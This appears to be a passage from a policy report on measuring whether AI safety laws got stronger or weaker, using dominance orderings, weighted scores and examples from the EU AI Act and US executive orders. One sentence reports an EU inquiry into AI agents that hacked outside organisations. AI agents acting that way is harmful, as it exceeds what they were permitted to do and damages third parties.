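Staffing is the weaker part. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, close to the New York Times figure of about 40 for the office's AI safety unit. A head count means little unless it is compared with the workload. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received the Commission's first requests for information, which leaves roughly one member of the unit for each company. If the number of developers doubled and the unit stayed the same size, the head count would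 not show that each developer was receiving half as much attention.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mills gives the date as 1 September. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should make violations more likely to be detected without adding inspectors.

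In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU AI Office had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Euronews report. If the AI Act's exemption for testing before release applies, the office's powers may be of little use in these cases, however many staff it hires.

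These are requests for information, the mildest of the powers, so they show that the office is active but not how far it would go against a company that resisted. Later counts of fines will be hard to interpret, because a year with few fines may mean that developers complied or that nobody checked. A better measure of how the powers are used is the share of known incidents that the authority followed up, along with how long that took and what the developer had to change. If the share falls from one year to the next while incidents rise, enforcement has probably weakened in practice, even if the office has issued more fines.

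## Calling a policy stronger only if no part gets weaker

After reviewers rank each part of a policy, they still have to judge the whole. Under the dominance rule, the most cautious method, a new policy counts as stronger only if at least one part became stricter and no part became laxer. Reviewers who use this rule never have to weigh a gain in one part against a loss in another, such as whether a new audit makes up for having fewer inspectors. But the rule leaves many pairs of policies unranked.

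### Four verdicts from two questions

Suppose reviewers rank policies on k dimensions, where a higher rank means a stricter rule. The old policy has ranks (x1, ..., xk) and the new one has ranks (y1, ..., yk). The new policy dominates the old one if yi ≥ xi on every dimension and yi > xi on at least one. Researchers who design software to balance several goals use the same definition. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024), for example, calls two options incomparable when neither is at least as good as the other on every goal.

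To reach a verdict, reviewers only need to know whether any rank rose and whether any rank fell.

| | No rank fell | Some rank fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Some rank rose** | Stronger | Not comparable |
| **No rank rose** | Equivalent | Weaker |

In this invented example, a government has an AI law and three drafts of an amendment, compared on four dimensions. The numbers in brackets are ranks. A lower compute threshold counts as stricter here because all the drafts would take effect on the same day.

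| | Current law | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers and businesses that use their models (2) | Unchanged (2) | Developers only (1) | Also models that developers use only internally (3) |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP (1) | Unchanged (1) | Unchanged (1) | 10^25 FLOP (2) |
| Testing duty | Developer tests before release (3) | Independent body also tests before release (4) | Unchanged (3) | Independent body also tests before release (4) |
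| Enforcement powers | Demand documents and impose fines (2) | Also order a model off the market (3) | Demand documents only (1) | Demand documents only (1) |
| Verdict against current law | | Stronger | Weaker | Not comparable |

Draft A dominates the current law because it raises two ranks and lowers none, while the current law dominates Draft B, which lowers two ranks and raises none. Draft C raises three ranks but removes the power to fine, so neither it nor the current law dominates the other. A draft that only tidied up the wording would be equivalent to the current law.

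It is tempting to settle the case of Draft C by adding up the ranks, which gives 10 for the draft and 8 for the current law. But ranks only give an order. If the reviewers had numbered the three levels of enforcement 1, 5 and 9 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the order would be the same, but the current law would win by 11 to 10. The dominance verdicts don't change under any renumbering that keeps the order. (Weighted scores, which do add up the parts, need a defensible size for each step.)

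### Why "not comparable" does not mean "equal"

The economist Amartya Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, applied this rule to ways of life. One life has a higher standard of living than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. Sen called the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering", which is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked. If each of two lives has more of something than the other, Sen wrote, they stay unranked until somebody judges how important the different things are.

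Two unranked policies are not necessarily about equal in strength, though people often read "unranked" that way. If the current law and Draft C, which are unranked, were equally strong, anything stronger than the current law would also be stronger than Draft C. Draft A is stronger than the current law, yet it is not comparable with Draft C because it has better enforcement but a narrower scope and a higher threshold.

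The difference affects how governments should word a promise. "At least as strong as the last policy" and "not weaker than the last policy" mean the same thing on a single scale, but not in a partial ordering. Draft C meets the "not weaker" standard when compared with the current law, but fails the "at least as strong" standard. A government that wants room to trade one protection for another will prefer "not weaker".

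That wording has a serious loophole, because two changes that are each "not comparable" can together leave a weaker law. Suppose the government adopts Draft C and a few years later replaces it with a law that restores fines but covers only developers, returns the threshold to 10^26 and lets developers test whenever they like. The ranks go from (2, 1, 3, 2) to (3, 2, 4, 1) to (1, 1, 2, 2). Each new law is "not comparable" with the one it replaces, but the last is weaker than the original, with a narrower scope, a laxer testing duty and no improvement anywhere.

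Comparing each new policy with the strongest past one would catch this, but a partial ordering may have no strongest policy. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. The original law and Draft C are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Reviewers can still require that no past policy dominates the new one, a test the final law fails because the original dominates it. They could also use the highest rank the country has reached on each dimension as the benchmark, here (3, 2, 4, 2), but that is stricter than any law the country has had.

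### How often the rule gives a verdict

The more dimensions reviewers compare, the less often one policy dominates the other. If each of k dimensions is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, and none stays the same, the chance that all rise or all fall is 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1−k). The chance that reviewers can call the new policy stronger or weaker is therefore 1/8 with four dimensions and 1/1024 with eleven.

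*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula for engineering designs. In the paper's computer-generated problems with two goals, fewer than 5% of the possible designs were not dominated by any other. That share rose to about half with seven goals and more than 99% with twenty. If a country judged its policies on twenty dimensions, probably almost none of its past policies would dominate another.

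Real amendments leave many parts of a law unchanged, so this rule can rank more pairs of policies than it could if every part changed. Suppose each dimension independently has a 50% chance of staying the same and a 25% chance each of rising or falling. With four dimensions, the chance of a "stronger" or "weaker" result is about 51%, and the chance that nothing changes is about 6%. With eleven dimensions, the chance of "stronger" or "weaker" is about 8%, which is still low but much higher than the 1 in 1,024 chance when every dimension is equally likely to rise or fall and none stays the same.

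The dimensions of a policy also don't move independently. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance is more likely when dimensions tend to move together and less likely when they tend to move in opposite directions. If scope always moved with the threshold, and testing duties always moved with enforcement, the four dimensions would behave like two and the chance would rise from 1/8 to 1/2. If any two always moved in opposite directions, the chance would be zero. A repeal lowers every dimension at once, while a legislative bargain often combines stricter duties with a narrower scope. The rule therefore tends to give a clear answer for repeals, which most people could judge without it, but not for bargains.

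### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI companies. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

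President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which listed it among 78 revoked executive actions. The revocation alone is easy to classify as "weaker", since it removed the scope, the thresholds and the reporting duties. But if the government had added even one new duty for developers at the same time, the old and new policies would be "not comparable".

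Executive Order 14148 added none. Apart from the revocations, it mostly directs officials to review the previous administration's actions. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to write an action plan within 180 days. They were to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy and grant exemptions in the meantime. All of these tasks fall on officials. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise classes the order as applying mainly to government. The new policy therefore counts as weaker under this definition.

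But the result depends on which dates are compared. On 15 January, five days before the revocation, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides capping chip exports, the rule restricted the export of model weights above a compute threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department did not announce that it was rescinding the rule until 12 May (*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

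If reviewers count export controls as a dimension of safety policy, comparing December 2024 with February 2025 gives "not comparable", because the reporting duty had ended but a new export restriction on model weights had been added. Comparing 19 January with 23 January 2025 gives "weaker", because the export restriction was in place on both dates. A government could exploit this by choosing a period that includes a gain. The fairest way to judge a single decision is to compare the policy just before it with the policy just after, including anything adopted as part of the same package.

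### From 2023 to 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Fortune (2026), welcomed the policy but criticised the administration for having to "redo something it hastily dismantled". The new order is stronger than the 2023 policy in some ways and weaker in others, although Warner's remark suggests a return to it.

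| | October 2023 | After the January 2025 revocation | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Models with advanced hacking ability |
| Reports to the government | Mandatory | None | Not mandatory |
| Government examination before release | Not required | Not required | Voluntary, with a 30-day window |

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A clause in the order also rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). So the new order is weaker than the 2023 order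 on reporting and stronger on government examination. The gain on examination is smaller than it looks because Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before release, though those agreements covered only the two companies.

Export controls aside, both orders are stronger than the policy in the period between them, when neither was in force, but neither order is stronger than the other. Sen uses this pattern to explain why people can judge soundly without ranking every pair of options. If two options are both better than a third, people can sensibly reject the third even if the first two are unranked against each other. Critics and supporters of the 2026 order could disagree about whether it makes up for what the country lost in 2025 and still agree that it is better than nothing.

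Some of the uncertainty about the 2026 policy may be temporary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* leaves the threshold for a "covered frontier model" to a classified testing process. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. Sen calls a gap of this kind tentative, because more information could close it. Publishing the framework would let reviewers compare the scope of the two orders, but it would not settle the conflict between mandatory reports and voluntary examinations.

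### When a trivial loss blocks a large gain

Under the strict rule, a government could double its inspectors, add independent testing and extend its law to internal use, and its policy would still not count as stronger if it also moved one reporting deadline from 72 hours to 73. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to put the reporting duty of Executive Order 14110 on a quarterly schedule. The order had covered large clusters with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, but the proposal covered only those at 300 or faster, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). If hardly any large cluster falls between the two speeds, the loss of coverage is trivial, but it would still keep the proposal from counting as stronger.

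The usual remedy is a materiality tolerance, which is a size of change that reviewers agree to ignore on each dimension. The new policy counts as stronger if no dimension falls by more than its tolerance and at least one rises by more than its tolerance. The tolerance should apply to gains too, or a government could claim progress for shortening a deadline from 72 hours to 71.

This makes the rule somewhat less simple, because a rank doesn't show how large a change is. Reviewers need a quantity, such as hours or euros, or a written judgement of what counts as material. They might ignore a 5% cut in a testing budget but treat any move to a lower-ranked testing duty as material.

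A government could also abuse a tolerance. It could cut ten dimensions by 4% each in one round, raise an eleventh by 6%, and pass as "stronger". Reviewers can prevent this by allowing the tolerance on only one or two dimensions per round. Losses that build up over several rounds need the remedy described earlier, a baseline fixed at the highest level reached.

### Who decides what counts as one dimension

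The verdict also depends on how many dimensions reviewers divide a policy into. Suppose a regulator gains the power to withdraw models but loses a third of its staff. If enforcement is a single dimension and reviewers judge that it improved overall, the policy can count as stronger. If legal powers and staff are separate dimensions, the policy is not comparable with its predecessor. A minister will therefore prefer a few broad dimensions, and an opponent can block nearly any claim of progress by listing many narrow ones.

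Splitting a dimension to manipulate the verdict can change "stronger" to "not comparable", but not to "weaker", as long as reviewers never raise the rank of a broad heading when none of its parts has improved. So two honest reviewers using coarser and finer versions of the same list will never reach opposite verdicts, though one may find the policies not comparable.

The best reply is to agree on the list before anyone drafts the new policy. Sen makes a similar point about the Pareto principle, the economic equivalent of dominance, which counts a change as an improvement if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. He argues that critics of the principle mostly accept the reasoning and dispute what belongs on the list. An agreed list will eventually go out of date. A list from 2023, for instance, might not have included tests of how well models can hack. Reviewers can add a dimension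 at fixed dates, provided they also score the old policy on it.

### Token duties and core dimensions

A government can easily avoid a "weaker" verdict. If the Trump administration had revoked Executive Order 14110 and on the same day required every AI developer to publish a one-page safety statement, the strict verdict would have changed from "weaker" to "not comparable". A materiality tolerance would disregard a gain that small, but a modest, real gain would still prevent a "weaker" verdict even if it came with a much larger loss.

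New York's amendment of the RAISE Act may have been such an exchange. It cut fines and dropped the ban on risky releases, but it also set up the new rule-making office. Because the office is more than a token addition, the dominance rule classes the amended law as "not comparable" with the original. That seems too lenient, since the law lost its only power to stop a release.

Naming core dimensions would deal with this. No material fall on a core dimension would be acceptable, whatever the government gained elsewhere. If the ban on risky releases had been a core dimension, the amendment would not have counted as stronger. The list has to be short. If each dimension were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a policy with three core dimensions would have a 1 in 8 chance of keeping all of them intact, and one with six would have a 1 in 64 chance. With a long list, countries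 would either stop amending their laws or ignore the rule.

A core dimension can also protect the wrong thing. Mandatory reports help a government spot dangerous models, but they also put sensitive details into federal systems, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could attract attackers. Sen notes that dominance reasoning has trouble when something is good in some cases and bad in others, and that looking for the underlying purpose it serves often avoids the problem. The core dimension would then be whether the government learns about dangerous models early enough to act, and reports would be one way for it to learn.

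This wording lets a government replace a poor instrument with a better one, but it makes it harder to judge whether the new policy is stronger. If the core dimension were mandatory reports on models above 10^26 operations, the 2026 order would clearly fall short of the 2023 one. If it were early knowledge of dangerous models, reviewers would have to estimate how many developers will volunteer their models for examination, and whether the models withheld are the ones the government most needs to see.

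## Weighing changes that point in opposite directions

The European Union amended its AI Act before some of the Act's main duties had taken effect. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It removed some protections and added others, which makes it a good test for methods that weigh gains against losses.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, keep technical documents and provide for human oversight. Some high-risk systems do sensitive work such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. Others are part of products, such as toys and medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

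The table lists the principal changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), measured against the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Part of the Act | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, sensitive uses | From August 2026 | From December 2027 (16 months later) | Weaker |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | From August 2027 | From August 2028 (12 months later) | Weaker |
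| "Safety component", a term that helps decide which product systems are high-risk | No definition of a safety function | The function must be meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety | Weaker |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development, with no set level | Weaker |
| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Systems already on sale have until 2 December 2026 | Weaker |
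| Most maximum fines for mid-sized firms | The higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover | The lower of the two | Weaker |
| Public register of systems that their developers judge not to be high-risk | Fuller entry | Shorter entry | Weaker |
| AI that makes intimate images of people without consent | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Stronger |
| AI that makes child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Stronger |
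| The AI Office's powers over AI systems | Systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model | Also systems from the same corporate group and those in very large online platforms, with detailed inspection powers | Stronger |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | Machinery law must gain matching requirements by August 2028 | Unclear |
| Overlap with product safety laws | High-risk duties apply in full | The Commission may limit a duty where another law protects people equally well | Unclear |
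| Use of sensitive personal data to find bias | Developers of high-risk systems only | Other developers and users of AI as well | Unclear |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The new definition of a safety component excludes AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, but it still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. It might therefore exclude a toy's voice assistant but would still cover a system that keeps the toy from overheating.

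The cut in fines is large for the firms it covers. The Act caps fines for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a mid-sized company with a turnover of €100 million, the cap used to be the higher figure, €15 million, and is now the lower one, €3 million. The cut does not apply to fines for prohibited practices, so it does not weaken the two new bans.

Some of the AI Office's new powers were transferred from national authorities. The Office can enter business premises, order a company to give access to its systems, and charge it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it resists. But the Office alone now supervises the systems in its remit, so a national authority that suspects a breach must ask the Office to act and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. If the Office is short of staff, the transfer could weaken supervision. The regulation provides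 for "adequate resources" but gives no number and leaves the matter to the EU's budget procedure.

The direction of the three unclear changes depends on rules or practices that do not exist yet. For example, the Commission has to write requirements into machinery law that give a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. If it copies the Act's requirements faithfully, the public may lose little. But the list of provisions the Commission must reflect doesn't include the Act's duties on businesses that use high-risk systems. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), a statement from a network of digital rights groups, points out that AI in machines can set the pace of work and monitor workers, which machinery law was not designed to deal with.

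The power to limit overlapping duties is just as hard to classify. The regulation forbids any limit that lowers the overall level of protection, but the Commission will decide whether a limit does so. *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, warns that the power could lead to further deregulation. The change on sensitive data would probably reduce both bias and privacy, and reviewers would have to score those effects separately before deciding whether the change makes the policy stronger or weaker.

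### What the Commission, industry and critics said about it

The dominance rule can't determine whether the Omnibus made the policy stronger, because the new bans are a gain and the postponed duties are a loss. Ignoring trivial changes doesn't help, since neither of these is trivial. Comparing the amendment only with duties that already applied would still leave a loss as well as gains, because the literacy duty had applied since February 2025.

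Most commentators reached a verdict anyway. When negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* presented it as making the Act easier for businesses while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. It added that the ban "strengthens protection for citizens". On this account, the deal added protection without removing any, which would make the new Act stronger.

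The regulation's preamble also says the changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks. This is hard to reconcile with a 16-month delay, unless the duties could not have worked in August 2026. The preamble makes a similar argument, that the technical standards companies need for compliance and many of the national authorities were late, so keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than the benefits justified.

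EDRi called the deal a rollback and urged Parliament to reject it. It argued that a "headline ban" should not distract from the delays and new loopholes, though it did not dispute that the banned images cause severe harm. It also said that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. If so, the EU could have added the bans without postponing anything. This doesn't change whether the package is stronger or weaker overall, but it weakens the claim that the EU had to accept the delays and loopholes to get the bans.

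BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) comes closer to weighing gains against losses. It welcomes the ban as an overdue response to the scandal over Grok, an AI tool on the social network X that people used to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. But it concludes that the amendment brings "significant setbacks", and puts the delay first and the exclusion of machinery second.

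Software companies named the same two changes as the ones that mattered. In BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026), the trade association's European policy director called the delay and the machinery exemption the only two true simplifications in the deal. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from CCIA Europe, another technology lobby, called the delay "the bare minimum" and the improvements minimal. The lobbyists and the consumer advocates mostly agree about which changes are large, but disagree about whether fewer duties are a good thing.

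Industry representatives were not the only ones who found the changes small. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, which argues that the Act regulates too much, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only gained time.

Industry groups mostly measured cost, which is a poor guide to strength. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the machinery change saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year, because the manufacturer no longer needs two assessments. The saving is the same whether or not the two assessments check the same things. If they do, dropping one doesn't reduce protection, but if the AI Act's assessment would have caught faults that the other misses, part of the saving comes from letting those faults through.

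The Commission and BEUC both care about protection and both count the ban as a gain, but they still disagree. Settling the disagreement requires deciding how much the ban is worth compared with 16 months of high-risk duties.

### Adding up gains and losses with weights

A weighted score makes that decision explicit. Reviewers give each dimension a change in points, c, which is positive for a gain and negative for a loss. They also give each dimension a weight, w, for its importance, with weights that add up to 1. The score of a new policy is then

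S = w1c1 + w2c2 + ... + wkck

and the policy counts as stronger if S is above zero and weaker if S is below zero.

Weighted scoring requires more information than a ranking provides. A change of +2 has to be worth twice as much as a change of +1 on the same dimension. The weights also determine how large a gain on one dimension must be to offset a loss on another. If scope has a weight of 0.5 and enforcement 0.25, a two-point gain in enforcement offsets a one-point loss in scope. Using this method therefore means assuming that a large enough gain on one dimension can make up for any loss on another.

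Suppose an amendment lowers scope by 2 points, raises testing duties by 1 and raises enforcement by 2. With equal weights the score is (−2 + 1 + 2)/3, or about +0.33, so the policy is stronger. Now let scope have weight s and split the rest equally between the other two. The score becomes

S = −2s + 1 × (1 − s)/2 + 2 × (1 − s)/2 = 1.5 − 3.5s

which is zero when s is 3/7, or about 43%. The amendment counts as weaker if scope has more weight than that.

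A reviewer could reasonably give scope more or less than 43% of the weight. Someone who thinks the three dimensions matter about equally would give it about a third. Someone else may argue that scope deserves half or more, because strict tests and strong enforcement powers do nothing about a model the law doesn't cover. The arithmetic narrows their disagreement to this weight but cannot settle it.

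### Checking a range of weights

Reviewers who cannot agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. They can then calculate the score across that range and report a direction only if it is the same throughout. This takes little work because the score changes in a straight line as the weights change, so the highest and lowest scores lie at the corners of the range.

If each of the three weights in the example can range from 25% to 40%, the amendment scores lowest when scope has 40%, duties 35% and enforcement 25%. Its score is then −0.8 + 0.35 + 0.5 = +0.05, so the amendment is stronger for every set of weights in the range, though only barely in this worst case. If each weight can range from 20% to 50%, the score runs from −0.3 to +0.9, so the direction of the change depends on the weights and should be reported that way.

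Some conclusions hold even without an agreed range of weights. The amendment is stronger if scope has less than a third of the weight and weaker if scope has more than half, however duties and enforcement share the rest. Between a third and a half, the result depends on how they share it.

Dominance is the extreme case of this check. If reviewers allow every set of positive weights, a policy passes exactly when it has gains and no losses, because someone can put nearly all the weight on any dimension that fell. Narrowing the range of weights lets reviewers reach more verdicts but requires them to agree on more in advance.

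The points need the same treatment as the weights, since they are also judgements. If the loss of scope in the example is 3 points instead of 2, the score falls to zero at a weight of one third, and equal weights give a tie. Index builders check for this kind of fragility. GGGI's *Methodology* (2020) for the Green Growth Index, which combines many national statistics, includes sensitivity and uncertainty analyses.

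The widest disagreement over how to weigh the Omnibus's changes comes from reviewers' different purposes. The amendment does not change the Act's safety duties on developers of general-purpose models or the compute threshold that brings the largest models under extra rules. A reviewer who cares mainly about catastrophes caused by frontier models will therefore see little loss, and may see a small gain in the AI Office's wider powers. A reviewer who cares about people denied jobs or loans by faulty systems will see the delay as the most important change.

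The Act's declared purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. If all of them count, it is easier to defend the verdict that the policy is weaker, at least until December 2027, because the postponed duties cover hiring, credit, education, policing and much else, while the bans deal with one kind of harm. Foo (2026), reporting on the May deal for Reuters, likewise described the rules as "watered-down".

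### How long the losses last

That verdict depends on the period reviewers consider, because the delay is temporary while the bans have no end date. The 16 months without high-risk duties make up two thirds of the first two years after August 2026, but only 13% of the first ten. The choice of period therefore implicitly weights the delay against the bans, with a short period favouring the critics and a long one favouring the Commission.

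By a rough calculation, if the bans and the new powers together give a quarter as much protection per month as the postponed duties would have, they would need 64 months, a little over five years, to make up for 16 lost months. If they give a tenth as much, they would need 160 months, or more than 13 years.

Part of the loss will also outlast the delay. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design changes significantly. The original Act had this exemption too, but the Omnibus delayed the duties by 16 months, so the exemption now also covers systems that first go on sale in that period. Developers can keep selling new copies of the same model after December 2027 as long as the design stays the same. In its critique *AI Omnibus*, the civic freedoms group ECNL expects companies to rush non-compliant systems to market before the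 deadline. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

How much the exemption adds to the loss depends on how often developers redesign their products. A hiring tool that is rebuilt every year will soon lose the exemption, while software for a rarely updated industrial product could keep it for a decade. Reviewers could estimate the effect in 2028 by counting how many high-risk systems still rely on the exemption. Until then, they should treat 16 months as the smallest likely loss, provided they accept that the duties would have worked on the original schedule.

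### Losses that a gain elsewhere does not repair

A ban on fake intimate images does not help a person whom an untested hiring system has rejected. Adding up points hides this, because the people who gain may not be the people who lose. One remedy is to name some core dimensions whose scores may not fall. A less strict one is to change the formula so that a loss counts for more the lower that dimension's score already is.

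The geometric mean does this. For three dimensions, reviewers multiply the levels and take the cube root, whereas for the ordinary average they add the levels and divide by three. Suppose a country at level 3 on scope, duties and enforcement passes the amendment from the earlier example, which changes those levels to 1, 4 and 5. With equal weights in both formulas, the ordinary average rises from 3 to 3.33, so the policy counts as stronger, but the geometric mean falls from 3 to about 2.71, the cube root of 20, so it counts as weaker.

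If the country instead starts at (5, 5, 5), the amendment takes it to (3, 6, 7). The product rises only from 125 to 126, so the geometric mean hardly changes. Under this measure, the same loss of scope lowers a country's score more when its scope is already narrow. This fits how the parts of a safety policy work together, because duties and powers only protect people from systems within the law's scope, and duties without enforcement may have little effect.

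The geometric mean needs a scale on which zero means that the protection is absent. If any dimension scores zero, the whole score is zero, whatever the country does elsewhere. The geometric mean is also harder to explain to a parliament than the ordinary average. Reviewers who use the ordinary average could calculate the geometric mean as a second check and treat a disagreement between the two as a warning that one dimension has fallen very low.

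### What the OECD's environmental index shows

Economists who study environmental policy have been building scores of this kind for years. The OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies?* (2016) explains that many people believed environmental policies had become stricter, but researchers had no reliable way to compare countries. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, created its Environmental Policy Stringency index, which combines information on individual policy instruments into one number from 0 (least stringent) to 6 (most stringent).

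The original paper, *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*, calls the index "a simplification of the multidimensional reality" and finds that its scores correlate fairly well with surveys of perceived strictness, measures based on environmental outcomes, and another policy index. Checking scores against other evidence is the most useful thing an AI index could copy, but also the hardest, because there is no long record of AI harms by country to compare them with. A good correlation across many countries and years is also weak evidence about a single close amendment, since an index can separate strict countries from lax ones quite reliably and still get the sign wrong on a change of a tenth of a point.

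An update under the same title, *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries* (2022), covers 40 countries and 13 policy instruments from 1990 to 2020. It added a group of scores for government support of clean technology to the existing groups for market-based and other policies. The OECD applied this new structure to all the years. If it had done so only from 2020, some countries' scores could have jumped that year without any change in policy.

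Adding a group also changes how much the existing ones count. If all groups have equal weight, adding a third cuts the weight of each old one from a half to a third. It also lets gains in the new group offset losses in the others. With equal weights, a country could relax its pollution limits by one point, raise its research subsidies by one point and keep the same total. Similarly, a government could drop an AI testing duty and fund a safety institute without changing its score. That trade may be good or bad, but counting it as neutral should be a deliberate choice rather than a by-product of how the measures were grouped.

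The index is also narrower than its name suggests, since it concentrates on climate change and air pollution. An AI index would probably do better with a similar limit. Reviewers can score "testing and reporting for frontier models" with a manageable list of questions. A score for AI policy as a whole would have to weigh rules on hiring tools against rules on bioweapons, and the result would depend mostly on that weighting. Whatever the subject, reviewers should publish the separate scores next to the total. A fall in the total from 3.4 to 3.3 would make it look as if the AI Act had barely changed in 2026, when it had changed a good deal in both directions.

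### Why counting improvements fails

Counting how many dimensions got stronger and how many got weaker seems to avoid these problems, because it needs no weights or points. The Omnibus table has seven losses and three gains, so by this method the new Act is weaker.

As with the dominance rule, the result depends on how finely someone divides the policy, but a count can flip from weaker to stronger. If a supporter merged the two delays into one row and split the AI Office's powers into five, there would be six losses and seven gains. Counting also assigns weights, because it treats every row as equally important.

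Fixing the list in advance would prevent this trick, but another problem would remain. Suppose everyone agrees on three dimensions, and a higher rank means a stricter rule.

| Policy | Scope | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a country calls a new policy stronger when it improves on two of three dimensions (scope, duties and enforcement). It moves from policy C to B, which improves scope and duties but weakens enforcement. It then moves from B to A, which improves scope and enforcement but weakens duties. Finally, it moves from A back to C, which improves duties and enforcement but weakens scope. The country has announced a stronger policy three times and has the same policy it started with. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections, with voters in place of dimensions.

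Going round in a circle is not the worst outcome. A count ignores the size of changes, so a government can combine two small gains with one large loss in every round:

| Round | Scope | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each policy is stronger than the previous one on two of the three dimensions, yet the last is weaker than the first on all three. A government could reach this result without planning to if, in each round, it announced two modest improvements and offset them with one deep cut that it did not publicize.

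Requiring gains on a larger share of the dimensions doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers list four dimensions and require gains on three, four policies can form a circle in the same way. If they list ten and require gains on nine, ten policies can form one. Circles become impossible only when no dimension may fall, which is the dominance rule again.

A weighted score rules out such circles because it gives each policy a single number, and a number that rises at every step cannot return to its starting value. With equal weights, A, B and C all average 2, so none of the three moves counts as progress. Checking over a range of weights also rules out circles, for the same reason, as long as every comparison uses the same range.

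That protection disappears if a government may choose new weights each time. If it gives 40% to each of the two dimensions that improved and 20% to the one that fell, every move in the circle scores 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = +0.4. The country can again announce progress three times in a row and end up with the policy it started with. As with the list of dimensions, reviewers therefore have to fix the weights, or their range, before anyone drafts the new policy, and rescore the old policy if they later change them.

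## How courts and treaties test for lowered protection

For decades, courts and treaty bodies have had to decide whether a new rule protects people less than an old one, mostly in labour, environmental and trade law. They apply non-regression rules, which forbid governments from lowering protection but don't require them to raise it. A country that left its AI policy unchanged would satisfy a non-regression rule but would breach a progression norm like the one in the Paris Agreement.

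These rules differ in two main ways. Some compare each provision with its predecessor, while others compare the overall level of protection, so a gain in one provision can make up for a loss in another. Some forbid every loss, while others allow a loss that the government can justify.

### The general level of protection in EU labour law

EU directives set goals that member states must write into national law, and many labour directives contain a non-regression clause. Under the clause in the 1999 directive on fixed-term work, implementing the directive is not a valid ground for "reducing the general level of protection afforded to workers". The clause is meant to stop a government with generous rules from cutting them to the EU minimum and blaming the EU.

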